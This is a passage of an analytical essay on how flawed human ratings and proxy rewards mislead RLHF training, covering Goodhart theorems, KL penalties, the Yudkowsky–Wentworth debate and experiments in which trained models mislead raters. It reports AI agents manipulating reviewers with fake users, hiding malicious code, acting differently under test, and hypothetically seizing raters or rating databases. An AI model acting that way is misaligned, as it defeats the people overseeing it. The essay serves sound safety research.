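The relationship can also help, because k is negative if the same care improves both clarity and faithfulness. At k = −0.5, the winner is worth 3.76, and the rater underestimates it.

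The overestimate of k × 2.51 is bias if the rater had good reason to expect the trade-off, and an evaluation limit if they could not have known about it.

### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show how limited resources can create such a trade-off. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot maximises a proxy objective that includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute uses more of a limited resource. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because lowering any that was still above its minimum would free resources for the attributes in the proxy.

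Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes engagement and revenue, which is the easiest of the four to measure, but leaves out diversity and well-being.

Suppose the site starts with 1 point each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and that no value can drop below zero. The system then gradually shifts resources to what the proxy measures.

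| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout the optimisation. True utility rises at first, because the site had neglected revenue and engagement, and then falls below its starting level.

The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually pushes utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. A large enough change in any direction must either be impossible or leave the world in a bad state, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns typically cause this. Each further gain in a measured attribute adds less value or takes more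 resources, while the omitted attributes keep falling to make it possible.

The theorem covers every optimisation method, but it describes only the end of the process. Before then, a language model that still wastes much of its effort may be able to become both clearer and more faithful. The theorem does not show when these gains stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The second is to change the proxy as the situation changes, always including the attributes where a little more of the resource would do the most good. In the example, those are revenue and engagement at the start. Once each attribute has 5 points, all four are equally worth improving, and the system should stop. The second remedy also requires that the system waste nothing and move slowly enough for people to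 react.

Their model lets the person see the current state before choosing the next proxy. A rater swayed by style could notice that the summaries had become too polished and change the instructions. But a rater who can't tell whether faithfulness has fallen wouldn't know that the proxy needs changing, so being able to update it helps much less in that case.

### Value plus error

The worked example depends on the fact that normal curves make extreme values very rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, by the AI safety researchers Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, examines other distributions. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The paper models the measure as H = U + X, where U is the true utility and X is an error independent of U. In one application, U is the quality of an AI-written research plan and X is a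 human rater's error.

Selection means keeping only outputs with H above some threshold. How the average U changes as the threshold rises depends on the tails of U and X, or how quickly their extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve.

Suppose an output needs a rating of at least 10, and U follows the normal curve from the worked example. The output could reach 10 with 5 points of quality and 5 of error, or with ordinary quality and 10 points of error. If the error is also normal, the probability of 5 points or more of each is about 1 in 10¹³, while that of an error of 10 or more is about 1 in 10²³. Nearly all highly rated outputs will therefore combine quality and error, and raising the threshold will raise both.

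Now suppose that the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x³. An error of 10 or more has a probability of 1 in 1,000, while the probability that quality and error are both 5 or more is about 1 in 400 million. So almost every output above the threshold has ordinary quality and a huge error in its rating.

Kwa and Thomas prove the general version. If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of quality, U, is sufficiently lighter, the average U of the selected outputs falls back to the average for unselected outputs as the threshold rises. Mild selection still raises average U, but strong selection undoes the gain. If extreme errors are rarer than under any exponential distribution, and U has no upper limit, average U grows without limit. When both tails are equally heavy, a top-rated output owes its rating almost entirely to quality or almost entirely to error, and the two are equally likely.

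The model fits the rater swayed by style, whose error, s, is independent of U. If a few summaries had an extraordinarily persuasive style, the top-rated summary in a large enough pool would win on style alone. The rater who cannot see w has an error of −w, which depends on U because w is part of U. The tail of w doesn't affect the average result here, because a rater who can't respond to w can't select summaries for its extreme values. The danger is instead that w may fall as the visible qualities rise.

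### When the error depends on the value

If X is independent of U, selected outputs are never worse on average than random ones, though they can be under the trade-offs above. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* was written to show that selection can fail even without a trade-off. According to an author comment on it, earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, had already covered losses from trade-offs.

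A reviewer of the post called the independence assumption implausible because a proxy behaves differently in different settings. An expert can normally judge a research plan well by reading it, but not if the plan contains extremely skilful manipulation, and the reviewer does not expect that failure to resemble independent noise. John Wentworth makes the related point in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* that the danger lies in how ratings generalise to unfamiliar cases.

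Kwa and Thomas agree that independence fails in practice. More ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to evaluate. Some excellent outputs, such as proofs that software can check, may be easier to evaluate.

It is also hard to find a weaker assumption that would suffice. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the rater is right on average at every level of quality and the errors have light tails. Quality is normally distributed, and the rater makes normally distributed errors only on outputs with a quality between −1 and 1. Very high ratings nearly always go to these mediocre outputs, because the rater makes no errors on the others. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the selected outputs' average quality as the rating threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because the better mediocre outputs need less error to reach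 the threshold. With either limit, stronger selection eventually stops improving quality.

Dependence may also explain the result of an experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The experiment trained systems on one reward model and scored them with a stronger "gold" model, which stood in for human judgement. As training continued, the two models' scores diverged. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the training score keeps rising while the score that matters falls. The experiment measured the gap between a reward model and a substitute for the rater, not how far human ratings differ from true utility.

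Heavy tails could cause such a decline, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in open reward models. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each of two models, and used one of the models to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the results for one set of random sequences were ambiguous. Their theorems predict no overoptimisation when tails are light and errors are independent of quality, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors do depend on quality. They could not search every possible sequence, and Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

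### A rare output that the reward favours

An imperfect reward can look accurate on ordinary outputs and still mislead training. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses a reward that mixes an output's true acceptability q, the probability that it is acceptable, with a spurious feature s:

reward = α × q + (1 − α) × s

At α = 1 the reward is perfect, and training on it raises average acceptability unless all outputs are equally acceptable. At lower values of α, outputs with more of the spurious feature also earn higher reward.

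In Gans's example, α is 0.6 and the original model produces three outputs.

| Output | How often the original model produces it | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The third output is the least acceptable but has the highest reward. The correlation between reward and acceptability across the original model's outputs is still 0.88, so a developer who tested the reward on a sample of these outputs would probably be satisfied.

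The usual training objective is the average reward minus a penalty for straying from the original model:

average reward − λ × KL(trained model, original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's output distribution is from the original model's. It is the average of log(p/p₀) over the trained model's outputs, where p is an output's probability under the trained model and p₀ is its probability under the original. The weight λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Under the optimal policy, each output's probability is its original probability times exp(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, so a smaller λ selects more strongly for high reward.

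With Gans's numbers, this formula produces an overoptimisation curve:

| λ | Share of the third output | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training replaces the second output with the first, which is better, and acceptability rises. Once the second output has almost disappeared, training can increase reward further only by producing the third more often. Acceptability drops below its original level when λ falls below about 0.008. Reward increases from each row to the next, so the reward column doesn't show this drop.

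Gans suggests that developers whose goals may change should consider leaving the original model unchanged and choosing among its outputs later. This helps if they have a better score by then. If they use the same reward to pick the best of 100 outputs, the third output appears among them 87% of the time and is chosen whenever it appears, so average acceptability falls to 0.47.

The mixed reward doesn't show whether raters overvalue the third output's persuasive style or can't see a serious fault in it. Like the theorem on deceptive inflation, the calculation requires only a gap between what earns reward and what is good.

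The strength of selection can determine whether a trait spreads or declines. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* states that, under this training objective, a trait becomes more common if exp(reward/λ) is higher on average among outputs that have it than among those that don't. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user. Of those, 90% receive a reward of 0 and 10% receive 3, while every disagreeing answer receives 0.5. Agreeing answers have a lower average reward, 0.3, and at λ = 10 their share falls slightly, to 49.6%. At λ = 1, selection is stronger and the few high rewards have much more influence, so the share of agreeing answers rises to 64%.

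### What a penalty can do

The penalty keeps the system's outputs similar to those the raters judged, where the reward model is likely to be most accurate. In Gans's example, the right penalty captures most of the possible gain and prevents the collapse. Finding that penalty requires a measure of acceptability other than the reward.

When higher ratings go with lower true utility, a penalty cannot make training on those ratings raise utility. Suppose a developer trains a system on the ratings from the worked example instead of choosing the best of 100 outputs. With normal curves, the average rating rises by the variance of H divided by λ, and true utility rises by the covariance of U and H divided by λ.

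| Rater | Rise in expected rating | Rise in true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2/λ | 2/λ |
| Sees everything, swayed by style | 3/λ | 2/λ |
| Cannot see w | 1/λ | 1/λ |
| Cannot see w, which falls by k per point of v | 1/λ | (1 − k)/λ |

Doubling λ halves both the gain and the overestimate. If k is greater than 1, the system gets worse at every λ, and a heavier penalty only makes the decline smaller. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise treats the penalty as a last resort that limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing it.

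The penalty also does not favour either of two outputs that the original model is equally likely to produce. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, derives from the formula that the original probabilities cancel, so the reward alone determines which output the trained model is more likely to produce. If a faithful summary and an unfaithful one were equally likely at first, and the unfaithful one has a reward one point higher, the trained model is exp(1/λ) times as likely to produce the unfaithful one, or 2.7 times at λ = 1.

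Keeping a model close to its original version can do harm when training would have improved it. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the reward comes from a check that accepts some cheating answers as well as correct ones. In one setting, training was making cheating less common. Raising the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model to 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty kept the system close to the original model's mix of correct and cheating answers.

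The penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then get an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the original model. Such a policy almost always behaves like the original model, but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous error.

Suppose the chance that an output's rating error exceeds x is 1/x². The original model then produces an error above 1,000 once in a million outputs. If the trained model does so once in a thousand, its average rating rises by at least 1 point, while its divergence from the original model is only about 0.006. If it instead produces errors above a million once in a million outputs, it achieves at least the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00001. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 1 point requires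 a divergence of at least 0.5.

This proof does not assume independence, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training may well produce a different policy. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier account of the result, objected that errors large enough to have this effect should be easy to spot as outliers. The reply conceded that they might be, and the post now describes such policies as difficult, rather than impossible, to detect.

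That post suggests that developers either put an upper limit on the reward or cap how many times likelier any output may become. With a cap of 100, a one-in-a-million output could become no more common than one in ten thousand. Picking the best of 100 outputs already meets this cap, because it makes no output more than 100 times likelier. Such a cap limits how far rare errors can spread, but it would not have helped the rater in the worked example for whom hidden quality fell as visible quality rose.

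### Other ways to restrain training

How a system moves away from the original model can matter as well as how far. Some developers periodically replace the original model in the penalty with the current one. In theory, k rounds of this are equivalent to weakening the penalty by dividing λ by k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports experiments in which the two approaches reached similar scores on the reward model, but the resets achieved a significantly higher true reward. The formula for the best policy therefore omits some effect of the path that training takes.

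The usual penalty compares the two models' choices word by word, so it also discourages harmless changes in wording. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) replaces it with a penalty that compares whole responses, using the reward model's compressed internal representation of them. This leaves the system freer to change in other ways.

Another approach lowers the reward where it is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues consider a group of reward models that score the same output, and replace their average with a more pessimistic figure:

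adjusted reward = −λ × log(average of exp(−reward/λ))

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a summary 8 and two give it 2. The average is 6.8, but with λ = 1 the adjusted reward is 3.6, much nearer to the two low scores. The adjusted reward approaches the average as λ becomes very large and the lowest score as λ approaches zero.

The adjustment works when the reward models disagree, as they may about outputs unlike any in their training data. If all ten learned from raters who liked polish or never opened the sources, they may all give a polished but unfaithful summary an 8. With no disagreement to penalise, the adjusted reward would still be 8.

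## The argument that rating errors are fatal, and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training a sufficiently capable AI system on flawed human ratings would kill the people who rate it. The argument is item 20 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to wipe out humanity. It has four steps:

- Human raters make mistakes that follow regular patterns.
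- Whatever predicts their ratings best will therefore predict the mistakes too.
- A system that maximises predicted ratings will seek out cases where raters are mistaken in its favour.
- If the system is capable enough, this kills the raters.

Raters make mistakes in predictable ways, such as missing more errors in assertive answers. Selecting for high ratings also selects for overrated outputs, and a reward model that learns the raters' patterns of error will predict ratings better. Yudkowsky stresses that a better learning algorithm would not help, because the problem comes from the raters and not the algorithm.

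People mainly dispute whether such errors would be deadly and whether training would produce a system that maximises ratings. Item 20 describes what would happen if a system were to "perfectly learn and perfectly maximize" what human operators reward, but it gives no argument that training would produce such a system.

### A little wrong everywhere, or very wrong somewhere

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, discusses item 20 with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Tyre expects a flawed reward model to lose some value where it is wrong, but doesn't see why a small, predictable error should be catastrophic.

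Wentworth agrees that a reward model can be slightly wrong without killing anyone, but only if it is roughly right everywhere. He thinks the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests that ratings are approximately right, when in many situations they are very far from what people want.

A short calculation shows why that would be enough. Suppose every rating is within ε of the output's true utility. Let A be the output with the highest rating and B the output that is really best. Then:

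U(A) ≥ H(A) − ε ≥ H(B) − ε ≥ U(B) − 2ε

If ratings are never more than half a point off, the top-rated research summary is at most 1 point worse than the best one, whether the developer chooses among a hundred summaries or a trillion. This guarantee fails if even one output worth −1,000 gets a rating of 10. A weak system may never find that output, but a system that searches harder for high ratings is more likely to.

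Wentworth mentions an exception for terrible outputs, whose ratings can be very wrong as long as they are still low. If an output worth −1,000 gets a rating of −10, the rating is off by 990 points, but a system that maximises ratings will still prefer any decent output.

Tyre objects that crude measures cause trouble in ordinary life too. At 20, Tyre tried to maximise pages read per day and ended up reading lighter books. Page counts already badly overstated the value of light books, so the example fits Wentworth's condition. The harm was small partly because Tyre could choose only among existing books. A system that could write its own books might produce millions of pages with one word on each.

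Tyre comes to accept that the danger lies wherever ratings are far from the truth. A more capable AI system will have options that nobody foresaw, and what it learned from ratings has to hold for those options too. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, thinks that Yudkowsky exaggerates this jump. Developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, so lessons learned by a weak system don't have to carry over directly to a far stronger one. Raters would then meet new kinds of output gradually, which helps if they can judge them.

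### Staged scenes and seized controls

Wentworth's first example of how poor ratings can be is everyday happiness. People's reports of how happy they are during an activity poorly match what they predicted beforehand or remember later. Queues might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of the memory of it. Wentworth also recalls research in which commuting affected happiness far more than people expected, while a crippling injury usually had less long-term effect than they expected.

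These mistakes mostly resemble rating bias, since people misjudge their own experiences. Wentworth doesn't expect mild optimisation for such judgements to cause extinction. He compares the result to the modern economy, which has made most people visibly well off but often leaves them not very happy or satisfied.

In one of his deadly examples, an AI system has learned that a person will look at pictures taken at certain places and times and then approve or disapprove. It arranges perfect scenes for the camera, and nothing constrains what it does with the rest of the universe. In another, the system locks the raters into mechanical suits that make their fingers press the thumbs-up button. In a third, it takes over the rating software and fills the database with approvals.

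The staged pictures exploit an evaluation limit. Even an ideal reasoner would approve of them if it had no other evidence and no reason to suspect staging. The suits and the database involve neither bias nor an evaluation limit, because nobody is judging anything. Better judgement would not fix those two cases, but protecting the raters and the records would.

The argument therefore depends much less on bias than one would expect from the phrase "systematic errors". Raters' fondness for polish makes outputs worse, but Wentworth's catastrophes require a system that can hide what it does from raters or take control of how they report their judgements. Yudkowsky allows for this in the same item, where he also calls human operators "breakable" and "manipulable".

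A commenter on the dialogue thinks an ordinary bias could be lethal. If people were asked how much society should be willing to spend to save one child from leukaemia, most would say there is no limit, because any other answer sounds heartless. A system that took this answer literally would spend everything on one child. The raters know enough to give a better answer, so this error is a bias, and its size is unlimited.

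Such an answer is most dangerous if a system learns from what people say in the abstract. Raters who saw a plan to save one child by closing every other hospital ward would presumably reject it. If they saw only the child recovering, they might approve, but much of the harm would then come from the missing evidence about the other wards.

### Raters who know everything

In the dialogue, Tyre asks whether the problem would disappear if the raters were all-knowing. Wentworth says it roughly would, because good outcomes and highly rated outcomes would always coincide during training. A system could not then score higher by pursuing ratings at the expense of what people want.

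But a system that pursues people's happiness and one that pursues ratings indicating happiness would then behave identically in training, so training would not show which aim the system had learned. Something else, such as which aim is simpler to represent, would determine which one it learned, and the two systems could behave very differently afterwards. Tyre calls this a serious problem, but a separate one from biased ratings.

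Both assume that an all-knowing rater would also rate correctly. But complete knowledge removes the evaluation limit without removing the rating bias. A rater could know that a summary reverses a study's result and still give it extra points for its prose. A firm limit on this bias would also limit the harm it does. If the rater never underrates anything and never adds more than 1.5 points, the top-rated summary is at most 1.5 points worse than the best one.

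Tyre then proposes raters who know only as much as the AI system does. This would require completely solving "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a system to reveal what it knows. Wentworth answers that such raters might be enough to keep the ratings from being fatal, depending on what the system thinks about.

A system can't reveal that a drug it recommends is dangerous in combination with another if it has never considered the question. Training could make such gaps more common. If raters mark a system down whenever it foresees a harmful side effect, training favours systems that don't think about side effects. It could also favour fixed habits that exploit the raters without any thought they could read. With enough access to a system's internal workings to read its thoughts, Wentworth would rather set its aim directly than train it on ratings.

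### Learning from mostly wrong labels

The blogger Zack M. Davis asked Wentworth how item 20 fits with evidence that neural networks tolerate wrong labels well. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. Davis wondered why biased ratings should then be fatal rather than just make performance slightly worse.

The network succeeds because the random labels are spread over all ten digits. Of 21 labels for images of a 4, one is correct by design and about two of the random ones are also "4". Each wrong digit appears about twice, so the correct label is the most common, by about three to two, and with enough images the network learns to choose it.

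Patterned errors can make a wrong label more common than the correct one. In the same line of experiments, researchers also concentrated the wrong labels on digits that are easy to confuse. As Wentworth reads the results, accuracy stayed near 90% while the correct label was slightly more common, and fell to about 50% when a wrong label became equally common. If the wrong label were clearly more common, he would expect the network to learn the wrong answer.

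Research summaries show the difference. Suppose raters label summaries as faithful or unfaithful, and 20% of their labels are wrong. The errors may fall at random, or they may all fall on polished but unfaithful summaries, which make up 20% of the total. A model that learns the most common label for each kind of summary produces these results:

| | Random errors | Errors on polished, unfaithful summaries |
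|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 20% | 20% |
| Model's wrong verdicts, all summaries | 0% | 20% |
| Model's wrong verdicts, polished and unfaithful summaries | 0% | 100% |

If the system being trained then learns to write mostly polished, unfaithful summaries, the model will be wrong about most of what it sees.

A critic in the discussion replied that labelling a digit wrongly often, but less than half the time, is also a regular and easily described error, and that networks cope with it. Wentworth answered that only errors that make a wrong answer the most common one matter much. Another look at the data showed accuracy declining before the wrong label drew level, so this explanation is incomplete. Wentworth himself considered the experiment weak evidence either way. (Experiments in which strong models learn from weaker ones' labels are a closer test.)

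So a network can average out random errors but will probably learn the dominant systematic ones, though this doesn't make those errors fatal. Davis's fictional optimist expects a system trained on ratings to flatter its raters somewhat, but finds this much less frightening than threats or bribes. The penalty for moving away from the original model should also make behaviour as unusual as threats or bribes less likely.

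Wentworth, writing in the voice of the fictional pessimist, replied that tricking people usually works better than threatening them, and that the tricks that work will be hard to notice. A system might learn to repeat a falsehood that raters and developers both believe, or to give advice that works at first but does great harm decades later, as leaded petrol did. Developers can fix problems by trial and error only if they notice them. These examples also mostly involve evidence that raters lack.

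### What training teaches a system to pursue

Wentworth points out that item 20 could be true even if training on human labels worked well. A system trained on examples of happy and unhappy people might learn to pursue happiness instead of the "happy" label, and then it would not be maximising ratings.

Tyre finds this fairly plausible. Given a trillion examples, from picnics to camping trips that people hated, a system might learn a concept of happiness that is vague but good enough. Tyre would not mind if the concept counted digital copies of people as people, but it would be horrifying if it also counted figures that act happy but have no consciousness. With enough examples, perhaps the concept would capture every difference that matters, even if it was imprecise about others.

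Wentworth has little doubt that the system would form a roughly human concept of happiness, and thinks things might turn out all right if it pursued that concept. But he doubts that training on ratings would produce a system that does so, because even if pursuing happiness and pursuing high ratings led to the same action in 98 cases out of 100, pursuing ratings would earn more reward in the other two.

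Tyre replies that raters would severely penalise any attempt to seize them, so training should remove such behaviour. Wentworth imagines a system that knows it is in a simulation. It doesn't put the simulated people in thumbs-up suits, because the real raters outside would disapprove. Once it can reach the real raters, the same reasoning leads it to put them in the suits. The system needs only an accurate model of where its ratings come from, not a long-term plan or any intention to deceive.

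In a lecture covered by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

Tyre's remaining hope is that a young system will learn that hurting people is bad long before it can model the rating process, and that this simpler lesson will persist. The system would also have to generalise by the right amount. If it generalised too little, it might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but see nothing wrong with birch-handled ones, and if too much, it would treat every lesson as a clue about what raters approve of.

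Wentworth thinks that highly general intelligence works mainly by modelling the world and searching for plans, which leaves less room for simple early lessons. Tyre is not sure, since GPT-4 seemed fairly general and may be closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. Evolution also gave people a desire for status that still works in careers that did not exist then. Tyre concludes that Wentworth's argument is a good guess, but expects the future to be strange in ways that neither of them predicted.

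Christiano agrees with the optimists that training a system to maximise reward does not generally make it want reward. But he thinks that very capable systems with many different aims would score well in training in order to preserve their influence. He also accepts much of item 20's reasoning about prediction. A system trained to predict human judgements will eventually learn the errors in them. Even if the training data contains no errors, a system that already has a model of people can use it to predict what they would say, and will then copy their mistakes in unfamiliar cases.

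In 2015, Christiano illustrated the difference with a video that shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. A system that predicts what a person would answer might label it an apple, while one that has learned what apples look like would not. Davis's optimist thinks language models are closer to the second system, because most of their abilities come from learning to predict text and RLHF adjusts them only slightly. The pessimist replies that a model trained on internet text has learned about bribes, so it will find raters' weaknesses more easily.

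Both effects are probably real, but neither side has said how large they are, as one commenter complained. Another commenter finds the optimists' case convincing for systems trained like ChatGPT, but not for systems that can discover a lot of useful new information and act on it.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

If people can recognise good work that they could not have produced, raters can still judge a system that is more capable than they are. Yudkowsky doubts that people could verify an AI system's most important proposals, including proposals for making AI safe. Christiano considers this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because verifying something is much easier than generating it in nearly every field of research and development. Jan Leike makes the same claim in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* about academic research, including research on alignment, which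 aims to get AI systems to do what people want. An audience member gave the example of digital signatures, which are very hard to forge but which anyone can check.

Wentworth disagrees. In an online exchange with Christiano, he argued that of all possible ten-page documents a human evaluator would accept as a good alignment proposal, only a tiny fraction would be right, because being right is an additional and complicated requirement. Another participant illustrated this with made-up numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a promising proposal picked at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct.

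Christiano objected that the same count applies to proposals written by people, where it clearly doesn't settle how often they are right, because nobody picks documents at random. Wentworth replied that human authors know how they arrived at a proposal, so they can trust the process as well as the result. An AI system's reasoning may be so unlike a person's that it can more easily produce a convincing human-style argument than reach its conclusion through human-style reasoning.

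They came closer to agreeing on what the answer depends on. Christiano accepted that fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. When it is long and well-informed critics look for flaws, he expects good work to become easier quite quickly, depending on the subject. Training on ratings mostly uses short evaluations, so his optimism does not extend to a rater who has six minutes to check twenty citations.

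Evaluators also need to reject almost all incorrect proposals. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is correct, and a panel approves 90% of correct proposals and 1% of incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it approves on average 0.9 correct ones and about 10 incorrect ones, so only 8% of the approved proposals are correct. If the panel approves just 0.01% of incorrect proposals, that figure rises to 90%. Rejecting some correct proposals matters much less, because the system can produce more.

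These percentages also hold only if incorrect proposals aren't especially convincing. Human authors make honest mistakes, but a system trained to win approval tends to make the mistakes that the panel misses.

Cryptography offers evidence for both sides. It is easier to understand an attack on a cipher than to invent it. But one participant in the exchange suggested that designing AES, the standard cipher in wide use today, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning how to recognise good ciphers. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure. If the estimate is right, checking a cipher looks easy today because cryptographers spent decades learning how to do it, whereas alignment researchers have had much less time.

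### Hubinger and Christiano on smarter systems

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes the problem almost entirely as a limit on what people can evaluate. He argues that overseeing systems less intelligent than people should not be very hard, because someone can read the record of what the system did, find out whether anything went wrong and fix it. With a smarter system, he argues, people have no reliable way to establish the truth, because its actions may be too complex to understand and its faults too subtle to catch. Hubinger nevertheless considers most current language models "pretty well aligned".

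A comment on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* proposes using well-aligned models to monitor the next generation, so that each generation would have to oversee only a slightly more capable one. This could work if the monitors are reliable, but monitors that learned to overlook the same things as their human raters could pass those blind spots on.

In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman. In mathematics, AI systems have solved problems that human experts had tried and failed to solve, but software can check many of the proofs. The harder test will come in subjects where a system is better than its evaluators and software can't check its work.

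Christiano has become much more worried. On 9 November 2026 he gave the first of that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, an article for Forbes Australia, that Christiano told the audience "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Field, Christiano and Hinton called RLHF a temporary band-aid, not a cure, because it rewards systems for high scores and doesn't teach them to genuinely help people. Hinton added that getting a system to produce answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals people intended.

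Christiano's main example was an agent based on Anthropic's Claude that the UK AI Security Institute was testing. According to Field, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, hid what it had done and created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was acceptable. This shows that current systems can manipulate a person who has to judge their work, but not that flawed ratings taught the agent to do so.

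According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. He put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His estimates cover takeover by any route, so they are not the probability that item 20 is correct.

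According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for faulty rewards to help for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) identifies obstacles to this. The systems' mistakes may not resemble human ones, and their solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot evaluate. Systems that share training data are more likely than human researchers to make the same mistakes as one another, so having one check another may catch less than it seems to.

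## Experiments on whether rating-based training teaches models to mislead

Experiments can settle part of this dispute. If training on ratings teaches a model to exploit its raters, people should catch fewer of its mistakes after training than before.

### Raters with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test with human raters on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a language model chose one of two answers to a question about a long text and argued for it. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the text, but the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take about 15 minutes to read.

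In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Raters had ten minutes to judge whether the program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, of which there were 34 on average.

The team trained the reading model in two separate runs, one using a reward model trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in the same task, and the other using a reward model trained on general Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The rule's results correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

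Thirty-five raters judged the reading answers and ten students judged the programs. None knew whether an output came from the original model or the trained one, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Change in approval | False-approval rate, before and after | Wrong verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
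| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness in any of the three setups, yet raters approved their outputs more often. In the first setup, more than half of the raters' verdicts were wrong. Raters were no less diligent with the trained models' outputs. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540).

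Wen and colleagues concluded from the raters' comments that the trained reading model argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests.

The false-approval rate covers only problems that both models got wrong, which makes the comparison fairer. But a program that failed one test out of 34 counted the same as one that failed them all, so some of the extra approvals may have gone to programs that were closer to working. In the published examples, the trained model's faulty program sometimes passes more of the benchmark's tests than the original model's and sometimes fewer.

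As a control, the team also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less. In the reading task, false approvals rose less partly because the control rewarded only the choice of answer, so the arguments stayed unconvincing. Raters often said they were unsure, which counted as withholding approval.

### A grader that never saw the story

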